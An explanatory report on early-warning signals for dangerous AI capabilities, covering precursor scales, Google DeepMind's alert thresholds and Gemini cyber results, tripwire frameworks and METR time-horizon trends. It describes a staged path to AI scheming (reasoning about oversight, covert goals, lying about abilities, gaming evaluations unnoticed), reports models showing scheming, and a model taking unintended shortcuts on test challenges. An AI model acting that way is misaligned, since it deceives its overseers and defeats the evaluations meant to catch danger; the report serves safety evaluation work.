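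The canaries were also harder to measure than they looked. In one of Li and Webb's experiments, some tokens always filled the same role during training, so a network could succeed by memorising each token's role. Networks trained entirely on such tokens scored close to the maximum on ordinary test questions, but their flip rate was near zero. An outsider who saw only the test scores would have concluded that these networks had passed the milestone. Distinguishing them from networks that had passed it required access to the networks' internals, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

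### Precursory capabilities

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for strategic deception, has developed a stricter version of the idea. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) divide a dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that it requires. They borrow from event-tree analysis in nuclear safety and give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs locksmithing, which requires skill with tools, which requires hand-eye coordination. The skills range from basic to dangerous, and each one the thief acquires brings the burglary closer.

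Pistillo and Stix use scheming as their worked example, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The scale starts with the system's ability to reason about itself and achieve goals. The next components are reasoning about oversight and about how other people can affect it, then reasoning that discovery would make its goals harder to achieve. The components closer to scheming are achieving goals covertly and lying about its abilities or goals, first under ordinary oversight and then under strong oversight. The last component is gaming evaluations without anyone noticing. They present the scale as an illustration and say a full version would need more detail.

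They want developers to tell government AI safety institutes about each component as soon as internal tests find it, before release. At the time, most reporting commitments took effect around deployment, when little lead time remained. A follow-up, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), proposes using the components as tripwires, each of which triggers safeguards agreed in advance.

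Because each component must be necessary for the outcome, a perfect test for one has a hit rate of 100 percent, and a negative result rules the outcome out for now. A positive result may still be very weak evidence. Suppose the prior is again 10 percent, but 95 percent of harmless models also have the component. Finding it raises the probability to only 10.5 percent, compared with 36 percent in the earlier example, where the false-alarm rate was 20 percent. The first components on the scheming scale, reasoning about oneself and achieving goals, are now so common that their false-alarm rates must be close to 95 percent.

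Pistillo considers several objections. Researchers may understand AI abilities too poorly to divide them correctly, and abilities may change faster than any list. Experts may never agree. An international standard typically takes about three years to develop, so it might be simpler to define existing thresholds more precisely. He replies that companies could start with the parts they agree on and work through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which can move faster than a standards organisation.

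His reply is reasonable, but the companies had agreed on few precursors. Pistillo and Stix report that Anthropic listed eight precursors to dangerous autonomy, OpenAI seven and Google DeepMind two. Roughly the only ones on all three lists were a model's ability to acquire resources and its ability to make or sustain copies of itself. Scheming is also an awkward example for an early-warning scale, because by January 2025 Pistillo counted it among the dangerous abilities that OpenAI's newer models had revealed.

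### Trading specificity for lead time

On a milestone map, earlier milestones give more lead time but are less specific to the capability of concern. For example, burglary requires hand-eye coordination, but so do surgery and tennis. Locksmithing skill has fewer uses, so it is a more specific indicator, though most people who have it use it legitimately.

An invented chain shows how large the effect can be. Ability A can lead to B, B to C, and C to a harmful outcome, and the outcome can't happen any other way. Suppose that 40 percent of cases with A go on to B, 50 percent of those go on to C, and 80 percent of those end in the outcome. The steps take 10, 8 and 6 months. The chance that the outcome follows A is

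0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16

The last column of the table subtracts the same 9 months of delay as the earlier example.

| Signal | Chance the outcome follows | False alarms per correct warning | Lead time | Usable lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 5.25 | 24 months | 15 months |
| B | 40% | 1.5 | 14 months | 5 months |
| C | 80% | 0.25 | 6 months | −3 months |

C is by far the most accurate signal, but it is useless here because the response comes three months too late. Watching A instead of B gives ten more months of warning but produces 3.5 times as many false alarms per correct warning.

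A fully effective precaution is worth taking at A if the loss it would prevent is more than 6.25 times its cost, and at B if the loss is more than 2.5 times its cost. This favours taking cheap steps, such as extra testing, at A and expensive ones, such as delaying a release, at B. If institutional delays fell from 9 months to 4, C would leave two usable months, and officials could wait for C, which is right four times out of five.

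Cremer and Whittlestone would rather accept false alarms and somewhat too much monitoring than miss a major change, so they suggest a low bar for calling something a canary. A low bar is sensible when the response is to watch more closely or hold a public debate, which is mostly what they had in mind, but it would be much harder to defend if every canary halted a training run.

Their way of choosing canaries also affects specificity. A milestone with many outgoing arrows leads to many outcomes by definition, so it is a poor warning of any particular one. This matters less for high-level machine intelligence, which would need a wide range of abilities. For a specific danger, such as help with a weapon, a bottleneck is the better choice, since it at least has to come before that danger.

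### Do abilities arrive in the expected order?

The canaries method assumes that AI acquires abilities in roughly the order on the map. Cremer and Whittlestone defend this assumption by analogy with engineering and cognitive development, where one ability often enables others. They cite the theory that a musical protolanguage made grammar possible in early humans, and they note that multi-layered neural networks led to unexpectedly fast progress in image and speech recognition.

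AI has not followed very closely the order in which people develop abilities. Claude Fable 5 did well on reasoning and coding tests but solved only 3.5 percent of the visual problems in *An Exam for Active Observers*, though people found nearly all of them easy. A map based on child development would probably have put those problems much earlier than advanced programming.

The evidence for a regular order is better within a single training run. Wu and colleagues saw their transformer pass through three phases: random guessing, a crude rule that favoured early assignments, and a systematic method. Howe's small models likewise formed one internal component well before the ability that depended on it. In both cases, the researchers observed the order as one kind of network learned one kind of task, which is much stronger evidence than expert opinion about AI in general.

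But even a plausible dependency can be wrong. When Li and Webb trained networks with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens and two rules, the networks solved new examples correctly while their flip rate was just 5 percent. They were using a shortcut based on simple token statistics. The symbolic mechanism, the supposed prerequisite for this ability, appeared only after much more training. The shortcut had limits, and small-vocabulary networks trained only on tokens with fixed roles failed when the researchers reversed those roles. But someone misusing a model may need it to work only in familiar conditions.

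Shortcuts weaken the main advantage of precursory capabilities, which is that a missing component rules out the danger. Suppose a model has a 10 percent prior probability of being dangerous, the test has a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, and 30 percent of dangerous models acquire the ability without the expected precursor. The hit rate is then only 70 percent, and a negative test leaves a 4 percent probability of danger instead of zero. That is too high to ignore when the outcome is severe, so developers would still have to test for the dangerous ability directly, even in models that lack the expected precursors.

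A map can also put milestones in the correct order and still give no warning. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method needs a time lag between milestones, and that one breakthrough could lead to the next very quickly. General-purpose training makes this more likely because a single run can improve many abilities at once. If a developer tests only finished models and produces one every six months, two milestones that are four months apart will often show up in the same round of tests. Testing partly trained models would separate some of them, but would require more frequent and more expensive measurement.

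## Alert thresholds and tripwires in AI safety frameworks

Frequent testing is of little use unless the developer decides beforehand what result should cause concern and how far below the point of real danger to set it. Most large AI companies answer these questions in a published safety framework, which lists dangerous levels of ability and the precautions the company intends to take at each. Google DeepMind's framework is a good case study because Google has published results against it since 2025, and successive models have reached one of its alert thresholds.

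### How Google's levels fit together

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, centres on "critical capability levels". Each is the minimum set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches the cybersecurity level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Other levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation, and accelerating or automating AI research.

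Early-warning evaluations measure how close a model is to a critical level. Google runs a full round before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, and again if a later version is materially more capable. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and extra computation, because testing it without them would understate what an attacker could build with it.

An alert threshold is set below the critical level. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next full round of tests. Google then assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves adding safeguards. The plan can also include moving the alert threshold if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level is still distant.

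Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, released in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. The aim is to notice less extreme risks sooner, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google updated for the new version. So far there is one tracked level for CBRN weapons and one for a model's stealth and situational awareness, but none for cybersecurity.

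| Threshold | What reaching it means | What Google does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A model may reach the critical level before the next full tests | Closer assessment and a response plan |
| Tracked capability level | Significant but not severe harm is possible without safeguards | Proportionate safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk |
| Critical capability level | Severe harm is possible without safeguards | The same, plus a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

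An alert can go off before a model reaches the tracked level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card for an August release, reports that the model reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. The testers still ruled out, with "reasonable confidence", that it had reached either the tracked or the critical level. Some experts had extracted accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. But average scores were modest, and the model produced certain details only with expert steering that a novice could not have supplied.

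### How far below the danger level an alert must be

Suppose that a developer's models improve steadily, so that ability doubles every *d* months, and that the developer tests every *e* months. Between two tests, ability grows by a factor of 2^(*e*/*d*). The worst case is a model that falls just short of the alert at one test, because nobody looks again for *e* months. Write *T* for the alert and *C* for the critical level. By the next test, ability will have grown to almost *T* × 2^(*e*/*d*), and this must not exceed *C*. So the alert has to satisfy

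*T* ≤ *C* / 2^(*e*/*d*)

The table assumes tests every 6 months and uses two doubling times, 7 and 3.6 months, for the length of software task that AI can complete. The evaluation group METR estimated these doubling times at different times.

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Highest safe alert, as a share of the critical level | The same, with 3 months to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 55% | 41% |
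| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 31% | 18% |

The last column is there because the basic formula only guarantees that the alert goes off by the time the model reaches the critical level, which in the worst case leaves no time to act. If the developer needs *r* months to prepare safeguards, the alert threshold must be no higher than *C* / 2^((*e*+*r*)/*d*).

An alert can therefore become unsafe without anyone changing it. Suppose a developer sets an alert at 55 percent of the critical level when ability doubles every 7 months, and the doubling time then falls to 3.6 months. A model just below the alert will reach the critical level in about 3.1 months, halfway to the next test. The developer can lower the alert to 31 percent or test twice as often. Google's framework allows either response if progress makes the buffer inadequate.

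The framework says Google sets its alerts "marginally earlier" than its critical levels, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If an alert were set at 90 percent of the critical level, a developer would have to test about every 17 days, given a 3.6-month doubling time.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) states the assumption behind the buffer, which is that if a model does not reach the alert, no model the company develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. The card says that the company tests at regular intervals and after any significant jump in ability, but doesn't say how long the intervals are. The dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index give a rough idea. Cards reporting full evaluations came out in November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro), February 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and August 2026 (Gemini 3.7 Flash), which leaves gaps of three months and nearly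 six, though internal tests may have been more frequent.

Progress is also less steady than the formula assumes. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 5.4 percent on Terminal-bench 3.0, a test of general agent tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose model card came out about three weeks later, scored 14.9 percent. Testing after each big improvement protects against such jumps better than testing at fixed intervals.

The formula also works only with a measure that can meaningfully double, such as the length of task a model can complete. A model that already solves 60 percent of a set of problems can't double its score. If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, the alert has to be even lower. For example, if attackers could get 1.5 times as much from the model as the testers did, the safe alerts in the third column would fall from 55 to 37 percent and from 31 to 21 percent.

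### The Gemini cybersecurity alert

Google based its cybersecurity tests on a study of more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), its staff reviewed each attack with one or two experts, who estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The critical level therefore depends largely on how much cheaper a model would make a major attack.

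The alert relies on a proxy for that cost. Google and an outside partner developed 50 challenges in which an AI agent must obtain a hidden piece of text using skills such as reconnaissance or writing an exploit for a known flaw. Twelve are "hard", meaning they would suit an experienced professional. The agent gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and needs to succeed only once. That scoring suits a warning because an attacker can also try many times, but it shows little about how reliably a model succeeds.

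In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first model to reach the alert threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached it. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. That count includes two challenges in which it found unintended shortcuts, because Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved them properly.

With 11 of 12 solved, the test was nearly saturated. Google had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that the model was below the critical level.

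A score of zero out of 13 is reassuring, but 13 is a small sample. If the challenges were a random sample of such attacks and the results were independent, a model able to solve a fifth of such attacks would still fail all 13 about 5.5 percent of the time. Experts also had to judge whether failing these challenges meant that the model could not cut an attacker's costs substantially, since a model that completes most stages and leaves the rest to a skilled person might still save that person a lot of money.

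The alert stayed on in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, but Google DeepMind again found it below the critical level. The testers also tried Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation on each answer. The cost of that computation matters because the critical level is defined by what attacks cost, and Deep Think did considerably worse once the testers accounted for it.

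Google DeepMind did not run the full set of tests on every later model. Its cards *Gemini 3.5 Flash* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* rely mainly on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the grounds that the newer models had no meaningful new abilities in the areas the framework covers. Testers still ran extra cyber tests on both models because of the earlier alerts. The card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* relies in the same way on the assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

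| Model | Date of model card | Cybersecurity result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | First model to reach the alert; below the critical level |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert reached; below the critical level |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert reached; 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 harder ones |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Alert reached; stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, below the critical level |
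| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Extra cyber tests; below the critical level |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Extra cyber tests; below the critical level |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Alert reached; below the critical level |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Judged unlikely to reach the critical level, from the results for 3.7 Flash |

### What a repeated alert is worth

The first alert was informative because it meant that a Gemini model had become good enough at professional hacking tasks that the next one might be dangerous. Almost everyone who followed the subject would have expected the fifth alert, so it carried hardly any information. If every new model sets off the alert whether or not the critical level is near, the alert has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no reason to change the estimate of how near that level is.

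The first alert came at least 14 months before the August 2026 finding that Gemini 3.7 Flash was still below the critical level, a gap much longer than a buffer built for a six-month testing interval would cover. This makes the earlier alerts look like false alarms. Google may have set the alert very cautiously, or the skills in the challenges may have grown faster than the ability to carry out a whole attack. The second explanation fits the Gemini 3 Pro results well, since the model solved nearly all of the separate tasks but none of the complete attacks.

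A third possibility is that the definition of the critical level changed. Google revised its framework in September 2025 and, according to Flynn and colleagues, "sharpened" the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that most need strict handling. The revision changed at least one result. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert under the old version, but Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did not reach it under the new one. Google considers the new version better calibrated to real-world harm, and it may be right. But when an alert switches off, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the change comes from the model and how much from the definition.

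The cyber alert has still been useful as a trigger. After it went off, Google kept safeguards in place and gave later models extra cyber tests they might not otherwise have had. The useful information now comes from the harder tests, so Google could restore the warning by attaching new alerts to them. One might go off when a model first completes any of the 13 simulated attacks, and another when one first completes four. The time between the two alerts would show how fast models were approaching the critical level.

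A tracked level would also help in cybersecurity, where Google's models have been between the alert and critical levels for longer than in any other area. The framework has no intermediate level of harm for cybersecurity, only a provision that Google may add tracked levels for other risks.

None of these additions would make the test much more specific. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* points out that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge. A model that finds flaws for defenders will also score well on a test of hacking skill.

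### Tripwires, paired indicators and coloured lines

Holden Karnofsky proposed criteria for choosing tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A tripwire capability should be part of a plausible account of how very large harm would come about. Preventing that harm should require difficult precautions, because a company can take easy ones without waiting for a tripwire. The capability should also be described clearly enough to guide the design of tests, and AI should be likely to acquire it fairly soon.

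One of his candidate tripwires is the ability to advise a non-expert on making and releasing a biological weapon. The route to harm is plausible, since some people may have the motive but lack the training, and a released pathogen could kill a very large number of people. The precautions are demanding because the developer has to stop determined people from getting around its safeguards and thieves from copying the model. Testers can check for the ability with an uplift trial in which novices attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work. Even a well-chosen tripwire marks the point at which the model is already dangerous, so a developer also needs an alert that triggers at a lower level of capability.

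*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from the French non-profit SaferAI, starts from the amount of risk a developer is willing to accept. It uses that tolerance to pair each key risk indicator, such as a test score, with a key control indicator, which measures the safeguards. When the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must meet a stricter target.

A hypothetical developer will accept an expected loss of $5 million a year from misuse of its model. It expects 100 attempts a year, each of which would cause $10 million of damage if it succeeded. At first, an attempt with the model's full help has a 1 percent chance of success, so the expected annual loss without safeguards is 100 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $10 million. Safeguards must block half of the attempts to reduce the loss to $5 million. A new model then reaches the risk threshold, which corresponds to a 4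 percent chance of success. The expected loss without safeguards rises to $40 million, so safeguards must now block 87.5 percent of attempts.

| Key risk indicator (chance of success with the model's help) | Expected yearly loss without safeguards | Key control indicator needed (share of attempts blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | 50% |
| 4% | $40 million | 87.5% |

If someone then publishes a new way around the safeguards and the share of attempts blocked falls from 87.5 to 75 percent, the expected loss doubles to $10 million. Google has started to publish something similar to control indicators. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately evaluates how much misuse the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat them. The 87.5 percent target looks exact but depends on a lot of guesswork, because nobody knows how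 many attempts to expect or how likely each is to succeed.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, use two lines to divide each risk into three zones. A model in the green zone, below the yellow line, is suitable for routine deployment with continued monitoring. If a model falls between the yellow and red lines, developers should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. If it crosses the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or both. The yellow line serves the same purpose as Google's alert but is tied to a more definite response.

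Tests of persuasion show how much a warning depends on where an organisation draws its line. When the two organisations applied their scheme in 2025, they placed most of the models they tested in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, because the models were effective at influencing people. Under Google's framework, somewhat similar evidence did not count as a warning. Google's testers told a model to change people's minds and compared its effect with that of flashcards presenting common arguments. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the odds of a change in belief were up to 3.6 times as high as with the flashcards, which was still below Google's alert threshold. The experiments differed, so the results don't contradict each other.

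### The case for and against a single line

The main advantage of a binary threshold, which a model either crosses or doesn't, is that a company can commit to a response before it knows the result. When a release is weeks away and competitors are close behind, staff have strong reasons to interpret an awkward score generously. A threshold published a year earlier leaves them less room to do so. It also helps outsiders hold the company to account, since they can ask whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the company did what it promised.

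Shared thresholds could also help companies coordinate. Google writes that the security levels it recommends will be effective only if the whole industry adopts them. A company that delays a release on its own loses customers to less careful rivals, but a shared threshold would bind all of them at once.

The main argument against a single threshold is that risk rises gradually, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. Two models on either side of it may be almost equally dangerous, and chance may decide which one crosses. Suppose an alert requires at least 7 correct answers on a test of 12 questions, and each answer is independent. A model that can solve half of all such questions will set off the alert 39 percent of the time, and one that can solve 60 percent will do so 67 percent of the time. The test will therefore miss the stronger model a third of the time and often trigger precautions for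 the weaker one. A longer test would reduce the error, but long, realistic tests of dangerous abilities are expensive.

Disputes over whether a model has reached a threshold are most likely when it is close, which is also when the decision matters most. If Google's experts cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, they label it accordingly and apply safeguards as if it had. They did this at first with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for CBRN weapons, until further analysis put the model below the critical level. In practice, the threshold has three possible results: ruled out, not ruled out, and reached. These seem to fit the evidence better than a plain yes or no, but they make the outcome depend more on the experts' judgement and less on the published threshold.

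Vague wording adds to the problem. Google's framework gives no numerical values for its alerts, and its critical levels depend on terms such as "sufficient uplift" and "severe scale", which careful experts could apply differently. One of the levels for AI research requires that a model "has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. Nobody can confirm that until the acceleration has happened, so all of the lead time has to come from the alert. Some of the vagueness may be unavoidable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be challenging.

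Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Google's 2025 framework included an exploratory critical level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google could not rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. Version 3.1 uses almost the same words to define a tracked level, which does not require a safety case. The change may well have strengthened Google's obligations, even though it looks like a demotion, because the old level had no explicit rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable, while the new one has such a rule and requires periodic assessments. Someone who had relied on the word "critical" would need to compare the two versions closely to see this.

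The advance commitment is also weaker than it appears. Under Google's framework, the company can still release a model that reaches a critical level for misuse if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. One factor in that judgement is whether other companies already offer similar models with few safeguards, because Google's release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for each company individually, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all, which is what thresholds agreed in advance were meant to prevent.

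Outside assessments have been critical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Hardly any of the companies had quantified how much risk they would accept or specified which capabilities would lead them to pause development. A later report, covered in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Sarma and colleagues at RAND also have reservations about tripwires.

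The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each risk it tracks. A model at "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at "Critical" could open up new routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place during development as well. Reaching "High" therefore gives some warning of "Critical", but "High" is already a dangerous level, and OpenAI did not base the gap between them on the time between tests.

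Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally came closest to a set of true tripwires. Anthropic committed to applying a matching standard of safeguards to any model that crossed a capability threshold, and to pausing if it could not. In May 2025 it applied its stricter standard to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for weapons, though it had not confirmed this. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, still describes abilities that call for stronger safeguards, but it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it relies more on regular published risk reports. These reports can convey degrees of danger and uncertainty that a single threshold cannot, but they make it harder for readers to identify when the company should have stopped.

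## METR's time horizon as a continuous trend measure

Testing a model against a threshold shows whether it has crossed the threshold, but reveals little about how fast a company's models are approaching it. A trend measure shows that speed by scoring every model on the same scale. The best-known one in AI is the time horizon, which METR has published since March 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project consider it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

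### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, and asks them to finish tasks as quickly as they can. If several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times as the task's length, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody succeeds or nobody tries, a researcher usually estimates the length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. A full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

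METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. METR (2026) gives the formula in a review of its own modelling assumptions:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula simplifies to *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), which equals one half when *t* = *h*. The horizon for any other success rate *q* is *h* × (1/*q* − 1)^(1/*β*).

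GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. Those figures imply a *β* of about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 has an 86 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person 15 minutes and a 26 percent chance of completing one that takes eight hours.

A "two-hour horizon" describes how difficult tasks are, measured by how long they take people. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so the horizon reflects how long the work would take a freelancer, not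 an employee who already knows the project. A long task also has to be a single piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### The trend since 2019

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, six years later, was just under an hour. Growth then seemed to speed up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

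In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, mostly because of the change of test. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

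| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| March 2025, original tasks, models since 2019 | About 7 months |
| January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026, with new and harder tasks | About 3.6 months |

The latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also found horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, had found the same rate and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending. The November figure does not yet show a slowdown.

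The November level of 27 hours is harder to compare with earlier ones. METR estimated 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Growing from 5.3 to 27 hours in a year would mean doubling every 5.1 months, which is slower than the doubling time METR estimates. But the two levels were measured on different tasks, and the earlier one is very uncertain, so the comparison is weak evidence about the pace.

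### Projecting a date

If the horizon keeps doubling every *d* months, the time until it reaches a target is

*d* × log₂(target / current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Those doublings would take 9.5 months at the newer rate and about 18 at the older one, so models would reach month-long tasks around September 2027 or in the middle of 2028. Reaching them means succeeding half the time at well-specified software tasks that would take a skilled newcomer a month.

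The same formula converts the width of a confidence interval into months of progress. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The top of the interval is 4.3 times the bottom, a difference of 2.1 doublings, or 7.6 months at the newer rate. METR made this estimate before a March 2026 correction that lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent.

| Model and task suite | Confidence interval | Width in doublings | Width at 3.6 months per doubling | Width at 7 months per doubling |
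|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 3.5 | 12.7 months | 24.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.1 | 7.6 months | 14.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Time Horizon 1.1 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 | 13.1 months | 25.5 months |

The long tasks added in Time Horizon 1.1 therefore removed about five months of uncertainty about Opus 4.5. Much of that gain disappeared with Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months later and has an interval as wide as the one Opus 4.5 had on the original tasks. The Opus 4.6 interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and does not take the central estimate of about 12 hours literally.

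The faster the time horizon grows, the less an error in its measured level changes the projected date. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the date moves by one doubling time, or 3.6 months at the newer growth rate. Choosing between the two growth rates moves it by nine months.

The growth rate also seems to be more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and allowing for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent.

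An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the slope of the trend. The slope changes only if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, but nobody outside METR can check this. Those people would finish faster than a typical professional, so the measured horizons of the best models would be too low, and true growth would be faster than the measured trend.

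### Why the strongest models have the noisiest readings

Unlike an ordinary exam score, the time horizon keeps rising as models saturate the test, but it becomes less and less certain. For a model with a two-hour horizon, the suite has plenty of tasks that the model usually passes and plenty that it usually fails, and together these fix the 50 percent point of the curve. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the suite has few harder tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1 has none longer than 30 hours. The position of the 50 percent point then depends heavily on the shape of the curve at shorter task lengths.

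METR demonstrated this with Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. Under the logistic formula, such failures are almost impossible for a strong model, so fitting them flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent.

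The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the times for the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80 percent of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have been overestimated, which raises the horizons of the models that pass them. One attempt to correct for this lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 25 to 40 percent, though METR could not rule out that no correction was needed.

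By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing suite. Fixing this requires longer tasks, like those in the November report, but the cost of timing people on them rises in proportion to the horizon. Suppose, with invented figures, that METR wants three successful attempts at each task, that half of all attempts succeed, that failed attempts take as long as successful ones, and that experts cost $100 an hour. A 40-hour task would then need 240 hours of work and cost $24,000, so 30 of them would cost $720,000. Thirty month-long tasks would cost about $3 million. If the horizon keeps growing at its current rate, the hours needed per task will grow tenfold a year.

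More money would not solve every part of the problem. A person needs a month to attempt a month-long task, and in that month the models' horizon grows by about a fifth. Researchers also have to find month-long tasks that don't split into independent pieces and that a program can score. METR will probably have to rely more on estimated lengths, or find some other way to rank difficult tasks.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

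With so few long tasks, the choice of tasks has a large effect on the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 6 of the original tasks took between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and suggests that a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. METR largely accepts that the choice of tasks matters. It calls this the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and its confidence intervals allow for it.

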